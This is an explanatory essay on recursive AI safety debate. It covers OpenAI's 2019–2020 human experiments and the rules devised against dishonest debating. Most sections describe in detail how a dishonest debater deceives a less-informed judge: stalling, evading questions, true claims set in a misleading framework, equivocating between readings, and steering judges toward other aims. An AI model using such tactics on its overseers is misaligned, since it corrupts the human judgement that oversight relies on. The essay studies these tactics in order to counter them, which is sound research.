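# Splitting Claims, Stalling and Refusing to Commit: Dishonest Tactics in Recursive AI Debate and the Rules Against Them

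## How recursive debate narrows a dispute, and where it can be spoiled

In AI safety research, debate is a method of training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check. Two systems, normally copies of the same model, argue over a question before a judge who knows less than either of them, and the training rewards the one the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. In a recursive debate, each round is about one disputed part of the previous round's argument, which narrows the dispute from a large question to a claim small enough for the judge to decide.

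Recursive debate addresses a limit of ordinary training by human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise when others are done well even if they can't do them, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, and there a system rewarded for looking right will learn to look right, whether or not it is. *Writeup*, a record by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist every reason to be lazy.

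Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second AI with an interest in exposing the first. They modeled this on the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by a very strong program is any good. But if another copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two copies continue until the game ends, the novice only has to count the score. In their everyday example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. After each of these moves, the judge might well have thought, wrongly, that the matter was settled.

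A single debate transcript is not enough reason to believe the winner. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. The hope is that systems rewarded for winning debates over a long period of training will end up giving correct answers, because those are the answers that survive. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still relies on this hope. It outlines, with hypothetical details, how a developer might argue that debate training limits the share of a system's outputs that are misaligned. Dishonest tactics threaten this hope because training will reinforce any trick that reliably wins for the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues bet that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They called this an empirical claim, to be settled setting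 by setting.

### One round of recursion

The complete case for an answer is a tree: the answer rests on several claims, each of those rests on further claims, and so on down to things a person can see to be true. For a hard question, nobody can read the whole tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation a human could judge can be too long for the AI itself to write out, even when the AI's own version is short. So the debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf, a claim small enough for the judge to decide directly. In the interview with Filan, Barnes describes one debater as having the tree in its head while the other walks down it looking for a bad leaf. If a capable opponent looks for the worst leaf and the one it finds is sound, that is evidence about all the leaves the judge never saw.

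By the end of 2019 Barnes and colleagues had turned this into a game in which human experts stood in for the AI systems. An honest debater defended the correct answer, and a dishonest debater defended a worse one.

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write at the same time, each offering two to four subclaims in support, in at most 250 characters altogether.
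2. Each debater then objects to the other's argument. An objection may target one subclaim or the way the subclaims fit together.
3. A debater facing an objection either concedes it, and the objection becomes part of that debater's argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the depth budget (the number of rounds left before the judge must decide) goes down by one.
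5. When the budget runs out, or when no challenged objection remains, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater pick the objection in step 4. If the honest debater wins even then, they should also win under more favorable rules.

Under step 5, a debater can make ten good points and still lose on the eleventh. Irving and colleagues intended this, and contrasted it with competitive debating, where a speaker is penalised for leaving some of the opponent's arguments unanswered. In their game, one demonstrated flaw is enough to lose the debate, because otherwise the honest debater would have to answer everything and the tree of arguments would never narrow to a single path. They also worried that human judges would find the rule unintuitive, and would keep believing an emotionally convincing point after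 seeing the debater who made it proved wrong on a duller one.

### Nine primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a toy dispute. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. In fact there are 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The false total must depend on a false count somewhere, and here it is in the lower half, where the dishonest debater counts 5 primes up to 10 instead of 4. The tree below breaks down the false claim, with the path of the debate marked.

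- **9 primes up to 20** (false, there are 8): the opening claim
  - **5 primes up to 10** (false, there are 4): the honest debater objects, and the second round is about this
    - 3 primes up to 5 (true: 2, 3 and 5)
    - **2 primes between 5 and 10** (false, only 7): the honest debater objects again, and the judge decides here
  - 4 primes from 11 to 20 (true: 11, 13, 17 and 19)

The dishonest debater cannot concede the first objection, since 4 and 4 make 8 and the opening claim is gone. It has to challenge, and so it has to defend the 5. The same thing happens one level down. At the end the judge looks at the numbers from 6 to 10, sees one prime among them, and gives the debate to the honest debater without having counted anything else. (This takes "between" to leave out the 5 itself, and the dishonest debater did try to profit from that word.)

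Suppose the claimed total *c* is the sum of the claimed parts *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the true total *t* is the sum of the true parts *t*₁ and *t*₂. If *c* differs from *t*, then at least one claimed part must also differ from its true value, so the honest debater can challenge a false part at each level of the recursion.

With 20 numbers this saves the judge very little work. Irving and colleagues describe the same game for all the numbers up to 2ⁿ. Halving the range each round brings the debaters to a single number after *n* rounds, or thirty rounds for roughly a billion numbers. The judge does some addition during the debate and tests one number for primality at the end. Zooming in works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether it gives the right result when a judgement has to weigh different kinds of evidence against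 each other.

### What the narrowing depends on

The prime-counting example makes the procedure look safer than it is, because arithmetic has several properties that most arguments lack. Narrowing a dispute requires all of the following.

1. A claim means the same thing in every round.
2. The subclaims, taken together, really support the claim above them.
3. A false claim leaves at least one false subclaim, and the opponent can find it.
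4. Each round brings the dispute closer to something the judge can check, and gets there within the depth budget.

A dishonest debater who cannot win the argument can go after any of these instead.

A claim with a fixed meaning can be refuted, so a dishonest debater avoids making one. It can answer vaguely or not at all, or it can choose words that allow two readings and use whichever suits the current round. A crude version in the vacation debate would be for Alice to say she meant Hawaii all along after Bob has beaten Alaska with Bali. Irving and colleagues say she should lose at that point, because Bali was a sufficient answer to what she had actually proposed. They also measured how much this freedom helps a liar. In their one experiment, two players see a handwritten digit, and each reveals half of a handful of pixels to a small neural network that must judge which digit it is. One player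 argues for the wrong digit. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar didn't have to commit, and won if the network guessed any wrong digit, the honest player won only 74.4% and 59.7%. The players were a search algorithm with full access to the judge, and nobody can misdescribe a pixel, so the numbers don't transfer to debates in language, where a liar has, if anything, more room to mislead.

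Vague or irrelevant subclaims can be true without supporting the main claim. Suppose the dishonest debater had defended its count of 9 primes with two other subclaims: that there are 4 primes from 11 to 20, and that primes are more common among small numbers than among large ones. Both are true, but together they don't establish 9 or any other total, and an honest debater who may only dispute subclaims one at a time has nothing false to dispute. Barnes and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in debates about physics, where a dishonest argument would often break the problem down in the wrong way and then fill in the pieces with individually correct statements. Their rules therefore let debaters object to an argument's structure as well as to its parts. The next round is then about whether some statements support another, which is usually harder to judge than a count.

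Stalling uses up the depth budget. In the primes example, instead of halving the range, the dishonest debater could split off one number at a time, claiming first that there is no prime at 1 and 9 primes from 2 to 20, then that there is one prime at 2 and 8 from 3 to 20, and so on. Each split is valid and leaves exactly one false part, which the honest debater correctly picks out every time. But after five splits the judge still faces the claim that there are 6 primes from 6 to 20 (there are 5), whereas five halvings would have reached a single number. For a range of a billion numbers, halving takes about thirty rounds, while splitting off one number at a time could take up to a billion.

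The rules can't simply ban running out of time, because sometimes the honest answer is that a question takes too long to settle. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to say so and win. In their test for a debate limited to 100 moves, one side tries to finish quickly and the other tries to delay. If the game is still unfinished after 100 moves, the claim of "too long" stands. They noted that this goes wrong if pleading ignorance becomes the best strategy for every question. The test also gives a debater with a losing case a reason to prolong the debate. Professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, but researchers have constructed legal games that last more than 10⁴⁷.

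### Why unchallenged claims count as true

The fourth tactic is to split a claim into so many parts that the opponent cannot tell which one is false. It works because of how the judge treats everything off the path.

In the primes debate, the judge never examined the claim that there are 4 primes from 11 to 20. It counted as true because the honest debater didn't challenge it. Barnes and colleagues made this a general convention by telling judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. Under that assumption, whatever both debaters accept is true, and anyone caught in a lie has lost. Catching one lie, they argued, can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases. The convention also lets people judge matters they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory, in which the debaters agree on the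 first three lines and Alice says the fourth is the first mistake. A judge who doesn't know what a "forgetful functor" is can still see that the fourth line follows from the other three. Alice can't then blame the third line, because she has already said where the first error was.

The assumption that one debater is honest is sometimes false, since two trained systems may both be lying. Barnes and colleagues defended it by arguing that the incentives still favour honesty. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge would rule between two liars. Barnes and colleagues left open how the assumption affects systems still in training, which are not yet playing their best.

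The convention of accepting every subclaim the debate doesn't pursue does no harm as long as the honest debater always finds the false one, because that one subclaim brings down the argument. If each claim rests on four subclaims and the debate lasts five rounds, the tree has 4⁵, or 1,024, leaves, and the debate visits one. An honest debater who knows where the error lies reaches it in five steps. One who knows only that the conclusion is wrong has to guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a single bad leaf. Objecting to all four subclaims at once does not help under the 2019 rules, because the dishonest debater then picks which objection to pursue, and picks one aimed at a true subclaim. Each round, the judge accepts the other three subclaims.

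The original theory avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. In the game of counting primes up to 2ⁿ, Bob knows which half contains the lie, even though the best algorithm the paper cites needs on the order of 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes. Formal versions of debate over a computation, such as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start by dropping an assumption of this kind.

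Human debaters found the weakness without any theory. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how to defend an answer that may be false. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer, and something an honest debater might plausibly say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats this with many more subclaims. It ends up either defending something true by luck, or holding a large collection of relevant falsehoods that nobody challenged and that it may now assume.

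## Refusing to answer: OpenAI's free-text physics debates of 2019

The rounds, objections and depth budget of the primes example came out of a failed first attempt. When Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving began running debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, two debaters took turns writing messages for a judge to read. The dishonest debater often found a way to avoid answering, although the team had expected the honest debater to corner them.

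### Questions, judges and a target

The team chose debaters who knew physics and judges who didn't, to mimic the gap between a capable AI system and its human supervisor. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that take careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level once a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it has melted.

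When a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts, the water level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. For example, 100 grams of ice takes up about 109 cm³, so with a 20 cm³ bubble the cube takes up about 129 cm³, of which 100 cm³ lie below the waterline. When the cube melts, the air escapes and the ice becomes 100 cm³ of water, which exactly fills the space the cube took up below the waterline. Someone who knows physics can still make a wrong answer to this question sound very reasonable.

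Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with one clearly correct answer but no single argument that would settle the debate immediately. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. Other questions looked promising but left so much open that when the team started to build the dishonest argument, they found a reasonable case for it.

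The two debaters alternated messages of up to 350 characters, or roughly sixty words. The original plan was to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was their accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might defend either the correct answer or an incorrect one. A debate that doesn't beat the harder baseline helps the judge no more than listening to one expert who may be lying.

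The workers rushed even after the team had screened for good ones, so the team brought in better judges, who could also question the debaters. These judges were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. That makes it hard to blame the failures on careless judging.

The team then dropped the statistical comparisons. Instead, they wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a real disadvantage. They made the change partly because it takes far fewer debates to notice that a format falls well short of 90% than to measure a small gain over a baseline. They were also looking for the systematic advantage for honesty that the theory predicted, and a small gain would not have been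 a sign of one.

### Ways of not answering

One exchange in the 2019 record, from a debate about floating ice, shows several of the tactics in two messages. The honest debater had just got the other to agree on a point, and asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, offered one possible reading, and then asked the honest debater to explain why two icebergs of different density should give the same answer. According to the team's note on the exchange, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to take control of the conversation.

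Without that note, the reply looks conscientious. An honest debater sometimes needs to ask what a question means, so a judge can't treat every request for clarification as a dodge. The reply also puts the honest debater in an awkward position. If they use their next sixty words to define "varying", the answer they wanted is another two messages away, but if they skip the counter-question and insist on an answer, they are ignoring a question themselves.

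Some dishonest debaters also ignored a request to focus on one part of their argument, or said the question was not specific enough to answer. Barnes told Filan that they would also respond to a criticism by claiming the real problem was in the other side's argument, or by pretending the critic had meant something else. This last tactic is close to what *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) defines as a straw man, restating the opponent's position in a weaker or more extreme form and attacking that. In its courtroom example, the defense says one timestamp is uncertain, and the speaker replies that the defense wants everyone to believe no digital record can ever be trusted.

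Barnes and colleagues report that, as a result, the debates often didn't zoom in at all. Each side repeated slightly different versions of its most compelling argument. This suits a dishonest debater well, because their best argument may be quite good and the flaw in their case is somewhere else.

Judges found it hard to track which objections and questions had been answered. A free-text transcript has no list of open points, and one message may contain a reply, a new objection and a question, so the judge has to work out which earlier point each one belongs to. If each message settles one point and raises two, about ten points are still open after ten messages. Debaters have dodged some of these and haven't yet got to the others.

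Filan asked whether this was just a limit of human reading comprehension, which a sharper judge would not have. Barnes thought the difficulty was more fundamental. Suppose a judge who reads perfectly closely listens to two physicists discuss a problem the judge doesn't understand at all. If each physicist says there is a flaw in the other's argument, the judge can only guess which alleged flaw to pursue. Both debaters know which flaw is real, but in free text the honest one can only point to it and can't keep the debate focused on it.

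### True claims in the wrong framework

Evasive debaters say as little as possible. In the team's other problem, debaters said quite a lot, making true claims within a wrong breakdown of the question.

The ice cube shows how this might go. Suppose the dishonest debater defends the answer that the water level rises, with three claims.

1. Part of the cube floats above the water.
2. When the cube melts, the ice in that part turns to water and runs into the glass.
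3. Adding water to a glass raises the level.

All three claims are true. They lead the judge to think about what gets added to the water, which makes it seem that the level must rise. They leave out that the ice below the waterline shrinks as it melts, making exactly enough room for the added water. An honest debater who goes through the claims one by one has to agree with each, and a "yes, but" objection will sound like a quibble about an otherwise sound case.

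Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater built the framework, making a compelling case that the honest one could only attack, than when the honest debater built it. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the same kind of imbalance between attack and defense in American policy debate, a competitive format for school and university teams. The team also worried about the advantages of speaking first or last.

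### Rules that force a reply

The round format of late 2019 answers these tactics more or less one by one.

Both debaters write their opening cases at the same time, so neither can set the framework first and leave the other to argue within it. Each has to make its own case and can also attack the other's. The judge sees the two cases side by side.

A debater who has to concede or challenge each objection can no longer answer a question with another question. Debaters can still ask each other what they mean, but only outside the main debate, where the questions don't use up the judge's attention.

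The next round covers only one challenged objection, so the debaters have to stay on that point, which the honest debater could not enforce in free text. Debaters also gain nothing by repeating their best argument if the round is about a different one. The judge decides only who won the final round, so they have one dispute to follow, with the earlier rounds as context. By August 2020, judges had five minutes for that final round, according to Barnes in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*.

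This also hurts honest debaters. The 250-character limit leaves around forty words for a claim and all its subclaims, so to save space the team let debaters label a piece of text with a number and refer back to it. More seriously, an honest debater who is right overall but has prepared one branch badly can lose the whole debate on that branch. Barnes and Christiano give an example from one of their own honest arguments about icebergs. They judged that the honest side would probably lose if the debate ended at one point, because whoever wrote it hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available to back it up. In free text an honest debater could recover by switching to a better argument, but dishonest debaters abused the same freedom.

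The team also couldn't say what a judge should conclude from a concession. If a debate ended because every objection had been conceded, the instructions told the judge to assume that each one would more likely than not have held up. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection, even a bad one, that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if they are more likely to win the argument about it than to win the debate after conceding it. They may therefore concede a bad objection because it does little harm, and the judge would be wrong to take that as evidence that the objection was good.

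### Which answer is better

Under the 2019 rules, each round was about a claim and an objection to it. Requiring claims to be true or false fits ordinary language poorly, because a sentence like "The king of France is bald" is neither clearly true nor clearly false when France has no king. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules so that each round starts from a question, and the two debaters give competing answers. Each debater supports their answer with subquestions and answers to those, and the opponent may propose a different answer to any subquestion. The judge decides which answer is better.

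This helps an honest debater who isn't certain. They can answer that something is probably true and beat a confident answer by showing that it is overconfident. It also weakens complaints that a question is badly specified, because the judge only has to compare two answers. For the physics problems, the team added a "question-definer", someone who knew no more physics than the judges, who could tell the debaters what the wording of the original problem meant. The question-definer saw only the debaters' questions about the wording, not the debate or the correct answer.

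The drawback is that "better" is a looser standard than "true". Barnes told Filan that it brings in the judge's preferences and, quite soon, ethics. She recalled a policy debate team that argued the judges should vote for it because its answer would make policy debate more fun, which would benefit students. She did not think a rule could simply ban such arguments. A question like "What should I do?" cannot be answered without them, and a technically accurate answer can be useless for the decision someone wants to make.

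### The meta-question

To deal with claims that were true but misleading, Barnes and Christiano had every argument include an extra question, called the meta-question, which asks which answer is better given the questions and answers provided in that round. A debater can dispute the answer to the meta-question like any other.

With the ice cube, the dishonest debater's case for "the level rises" would now look like this.

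- Does part of the cube float above the water? *Yes.*
- Where does the ice in that part go when it melts? *Into the glass.*
- What does adding water to a glass do? *It raises the level.*
- Given these answers, is "it rises" or "it stays the same" the better answer? *It rises.*

The honest debater accepts the first three answers and disputes the fourth. The next round is about whether those three answers show that the level rises, and the honest debater can add what the framework left out. It can ask how much water 100 grams of floating ice displaces (100 grams), how much water the ice melts into (also 100 grams), and how much of that meltwater is left over after filling the space the ice took up below the waterline (none). The level therefore stays the same. The dishonest debater must now argue that one of these answers is wrong or that they are irrelevant, and a judge can settle either dispute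 much more easily than the original problem.

The 2019 rules already allowed a debater to object to the overall structure of an argument. But the meta-question appears in every round, and the dishonest debater has to answer it.

It works here because the honest debater knows what is missing. Being able to dispute the conclusion doesn't help an honest debater who is sure it is wrong but can't say why the steps don't lead to it. Some debates will also now end on the harder kind of judgement, about whether a set of statements supports an answer.

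The meta-question also does not address framing that leaves the verdict unchanged. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wants both to win and to influence the judge on some other matter. The debater can usually choose among many winning arguments. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater that shades its reports slightly still wins, and the information that reaches the judge about the other matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An opponent that cares only about winning has no reason to object.

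### How good the evidence is

The team published its observations but no success rates. The 2019 and December 2020 records do not include the number of debates, a comparison of free text with the structured format, or any claim that the 90% target was met. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they had done, which she called "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be AI systems. She played both sides herself in at least one of the debates.

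This evidence is good enough for the tactics. Anyone can read the exchange about unevenly frozen ice and see that the move works, and an AI system trained to win debates would have a strong incentive to find it. The case for the remedies is weaker, because it rests on an argument that each rule blocks a way of escaping and on the team's impression that the rules did so in practice. Barnes said that problems like failing to focus on the right point were ones "we think we just fixed."

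To get a harder test, Barnes advertised in August 2020 for people who were very good at argumentation and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win, to take on the team's trained honest debaters. She thought the honest side ought to win if it understood its answer and had practiced a bit. If the volunteers failed, the team planned to recruit more of them or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December report gives no results from this, but it describes how the team had started to select judges. Candidates had to answer all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful readers whom the debate problems could still confuse.

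All these rules assume that the judge follows them. Barnes and Hubinger had considered a debater who stops discussing the question and tells the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they pick the right side. Barnes suggested that monitors could watch for suspicious messages or the rules could ban certain kinds of rhetoric, but in the 2019 and 2020 experiments, judges were simply trusted to follow the instructions.

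Free-text debate is still in use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had AI systems debate for three rounds and instructed them to use logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric and never to concede. The instructions also tell debaters to counter their opponent's critiques, but include no way to make a debater answer a particular one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI judges, predicts that with current models and protocols, debate training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless additional measures restrict what they can do.

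There may be a simpler fix than recursion. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post about what AI researchers could learn from competitive debate, one researcher proposed two rules for free-text debate, both enforced by the judge. Each side must present its complete case in its first speech, and after that it may only add arguments that respond directly to something new. Stalling would be harder because a debater who skipped a point when it first came up couldn't return to it later. But the rules only work for cases short enough to write out in full, and recursion was meant to handle arguments far too long for that.

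Recursion created new problems. A dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question, so that it never reached anything the judge could decide. Debaters also had to rest each round on one short claim, so the meaning of its words mattered a great deal. A dishonest debater could leave that meaning open until they knew which part of their argument was under attack.

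## A claim that changes its meaning between rounds: the iceberg, the primes and cross-examination

A concept is hard to define precisely in 250 characters, especially if it is new to the judge, and dishonest debaters in the 2019 experiments exploited this.

### Two primes between 5 and 10

In the debate about primes, the dishonest debater claimed that there are 5 primes up to 10, made up of 3 primes up to 5 and 2 primes between 5 and 10. The count of 2 is right if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, because the primes in that range are then 5 and 7. If the range starts just after 5, the only prime in it is 7.

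The argument fails on either reading. If the range includes 5, both counts are true, but the debater has counted 5 twice and the total is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. If the range excludes 5, the counts can be added, but one of them is wrong and the total is 3 + 1 = 4.

The dishonest debater avoids being caught only by using both readings. When the honest debater disputes the count of 2, the dishonest one lists 5 and 7. When the honest debater disputes the addition, the dishonest one explains that the ranges don't overlap, so the counts can be added. Each reply sounds fine by itself, and the judge never sees them together because the final round will contain only one.

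In the sample debate that Barnes and colleagues published, a single question is enough. The honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10. That makes the count of 2 false, so the honest debater objects to it. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest one would have objected that the two counts don't add up to the total. The question has to come first so that the honest debater knows the answer before choosing what to attack.

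### An iceberg with and without its air

Real physics debates produced a harder case. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. Debater A, who was defending a wrong answer, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside.)

The ice cube from the physics problem has 100 grams of ice and a 20 cm³ bubble, and it floats with 100 cm³ under water. If the bubble lies entirely below the waterline, the submerged part consists of 80 cm³ of ice and 20 cm³ of air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice still weighs the same, so 100 cm³ are still under water, but now all of it is ice. The cube has indeed sunk lower, and more ice is under water, but the water level hasn't moved.

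| What "its displacement" covers | Before the air escapes | After | "Its displacement increases" | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air together | 100 cm³ | 100 cm³ | False | Yes |
| Ice alone | 80 cm³ | 100 cm³ | True | No |

If debater B disputes that the displacement increases, A talks about the ice alone. If B disputes that the water would spill over, A talks about the whole iceberg, air included. Someone who understands floating will notice the switch, but the judges in these debates were there because they found such problems confusing.

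Barnes and colleagues found more readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg." It might be the volume of ice below the waterline, or the displacement that the weight of the ice causes, which is larger because the submerged air also takes up room. "Weight" might be mass times gravity, or the force with which the iceberg presses down, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys it up. The iceberg also displaces some air. Any of these choices can decide whether a sentence about displacement is true.

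### One sentence, two claims

Call the ambiguous claim X and the conclusion Y. The dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X has two reasonable readings:

- X₁, which is true but does not imply Y;
- X₂, which implies Y but is false.

The debater claims to have meant X₁ when the opponent attacks the truth of X, and X₂ when the opponent attacks the step from X to Y. No single reading supports both X and the step to Y. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend.

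Recursion makes the trick easier. In an ordinary essay, "X is true" and "X implies Y" appear a few lines apart, so a careful reader can compare them. In a recursive debate they go down different branches, and the judge rules on only one. The judge also sees that claim without the surrounding argument, which would have made clear what its words meant.

The judge can't rule that whoever makes an ambiguous claim loses, because the honest debater will make some too. Forty words aren't enough to define displacement properly and also argue about it.

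The honest debater can instead try to explain the switch to the judge. In a sample reply from Barnes and colleagues, the debater points out that the other side first used the claim to argue that the total displacement increases and is now defending only an increase for the ice. The reply is hard to follow, and at 222 characters it would use up nearly all the space the honest debater has for that round. The team found that such replies sometimes worked but not reliably, and expected them to work less well with concepts less familiar than volume.

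### When no answer settles the meaning

If X has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent meant. This stops working when settling X's meaning would take more text than the judge can read. At least two readings then remain after any number of clarifications, and the dishonest debater can still choose between them.

The team's example is a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state, meaning everything in its memory at a given moment, is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the program ends in state C and supports this by describing the state at the start, halfway through, and at the end.

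If the judge could read whole states, the honest debater could always tell which half of the run contained an error, and halving the run each round would narrow the dispute to a single step after *n* rounds, as with the primes.

But the dishonest debater has only described the halfway state, and a short description fits a huge number of different states. In the first round the honest debater can still manage. Exactly one halfway state follows from the real starting state, and in the team's setup exactly one leads to the claimed end. Since the claim is false, these two states differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for that bit. If it matches the state that follows from the start, it can't lead to the claimed end, so the error is in the second half. If it matches the state that leads to the end, the error is in the first half. (The write-up has the two halves the other way round,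 apparently by a slip.)

In the next round this no longer works, because the stretch under dispute now begins or ends with a state that the debater has only described, and its beginning, middle and end are all vague. Each half, taken alone, may have a vast number of ways to fill it in that make a correct run. No single middle fits both halves, so the claim is still false, but the honest debater can't tell which half to attack.

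Suppose the state has a million bits and each question settles one of them. After a thousand questions, 999,000 bits are still open, and the dishonest debater can choose each one to suit whichever half the debate has reached. A reader who commented on the work of Barnes and colleagues compared this kind of cheating to a guessing game in which one player is supposed to think of a word and the other asks questions about it. Whenever the questions get close, the first player quietly switches to another word that fits all the answers so far, without ever committing to one.

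### Questioning a saved copy

The remedy relies on saving an exact copy of a debater in the middle of a debate, which is possible with software but not with people. Barnes and colleagues called this remedy cross-examination, and the idea came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss.

1. When a debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of that debater as it is at that moment.
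2. Later, the opponent picks one of these earlier texts and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It knows the debate up to the point where the system saved it. It does not know what objections came afterwards or which branch the debate went down.
4. The opponent may put the question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten. The copies can't communicate with one another.
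5. The opponent may show the judge one question and its answer, which takes the place of an argument in that round. The rest of the questioning happens outside the main debate and costs the judge no time.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. The copy can't tailor its answer to help in the current branch because it doesn't know which branch that is.

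If the copies usually answer that they mean only the ice, the honest debater grants that the displacement increases and argues that this doesn't make the water spill over. If the dishonest debater then switches to the whole iceberg, the honest one can quote a copy's answer. If the copies usually answer that they mean ice and air, the honest debater attacks the earlier part of the argument, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower in the water. If the copies contradict each other, the honest debater can show that to the judge, who has instructions to assume that one side never lies or misleads.

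Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater much. If each copy picks one of the two readings with equal probability, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 in 1,024. If each copy picks the same reading with 90% probability, all ten agree about 35% of the time, but then the honest debater can plan for that reading.

The same rule applies to honest debaters. The judge sees only the answer a debater likes best out of its ten tries, so if an honest debater's copies word something carelessly one time in twenty, the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer to quote. Another commenter asked whether honest arguments could run into trouble because a term does change its meaning, as when a symbol stands for 2 in one place and for 4 after someone has squared it, but thought that showing the judge the context would probably prevent this.

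Debaters can also use cross-examination to collect claims they both accept before the main argument starts. They can use it to get an opponent to take a position on a question the opponent would rather avoid, which the honest debaters in the free-text debates had failed to do. Barnes told Filan that saved copies were one of the things that made debate feel much more promising to her. She added that people who picture human debates tend to underrate the proposal, because hardly anyone has tried to design human debates to favor the truth.

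A reply in the comments states the general principle that a question asked within a debate means whatever a snapshot of the questioner, taken when they wrote it, would say it means. This has some odd results. One reader suggested the question "should I eat whatever you think I should eat for dinner tonight?" If someone asks the snapshot whether this is the same as asking about potatoes, it can't answer, since it doesn't know what the debater thinks. It could only say whether the two questions would be the same if the debater thought the questioner should eat potatoes. The reply's author was less sure how to define the opening question of a debate, which a human asks.

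### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also deals with the long computation. The honest debater can ask copies from the start of the debate for any bit of the program's memory at any moment. Suppose that for every such bit, the copies give one answer more than half the time. Together, these majority answers form a complete record of the run, though it is too long to write down. The final state in the record is wrong, so some step in it doesn't follow from the one before.

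The honest debater steers the debate towards that step by repeatedly halving the record, as if the opponent had published all of it in advance. A single step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them. If the dishonest debater gives the bits in the record, the judge sees a step that breaks the program's rules. If the dishonest debater changes a bit, the honest one asks early copies for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction. If the copies are evenly split on some bit, two of them will soon contradict each other.

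Barnes and colleagues describe the gain in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. Debate without cross-examination can't go further, because a computer could work out who wins by searching through all possible transcripts, which takes only enough memory to hold one transcript at a time.

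According to Barnes and colleagues, debate with cross-examination can answer any question in NEXP. This is roughly the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check, though the proof may be exponentially long. Most computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, the class debate can handle without cross-examination, but nobody has proved it.

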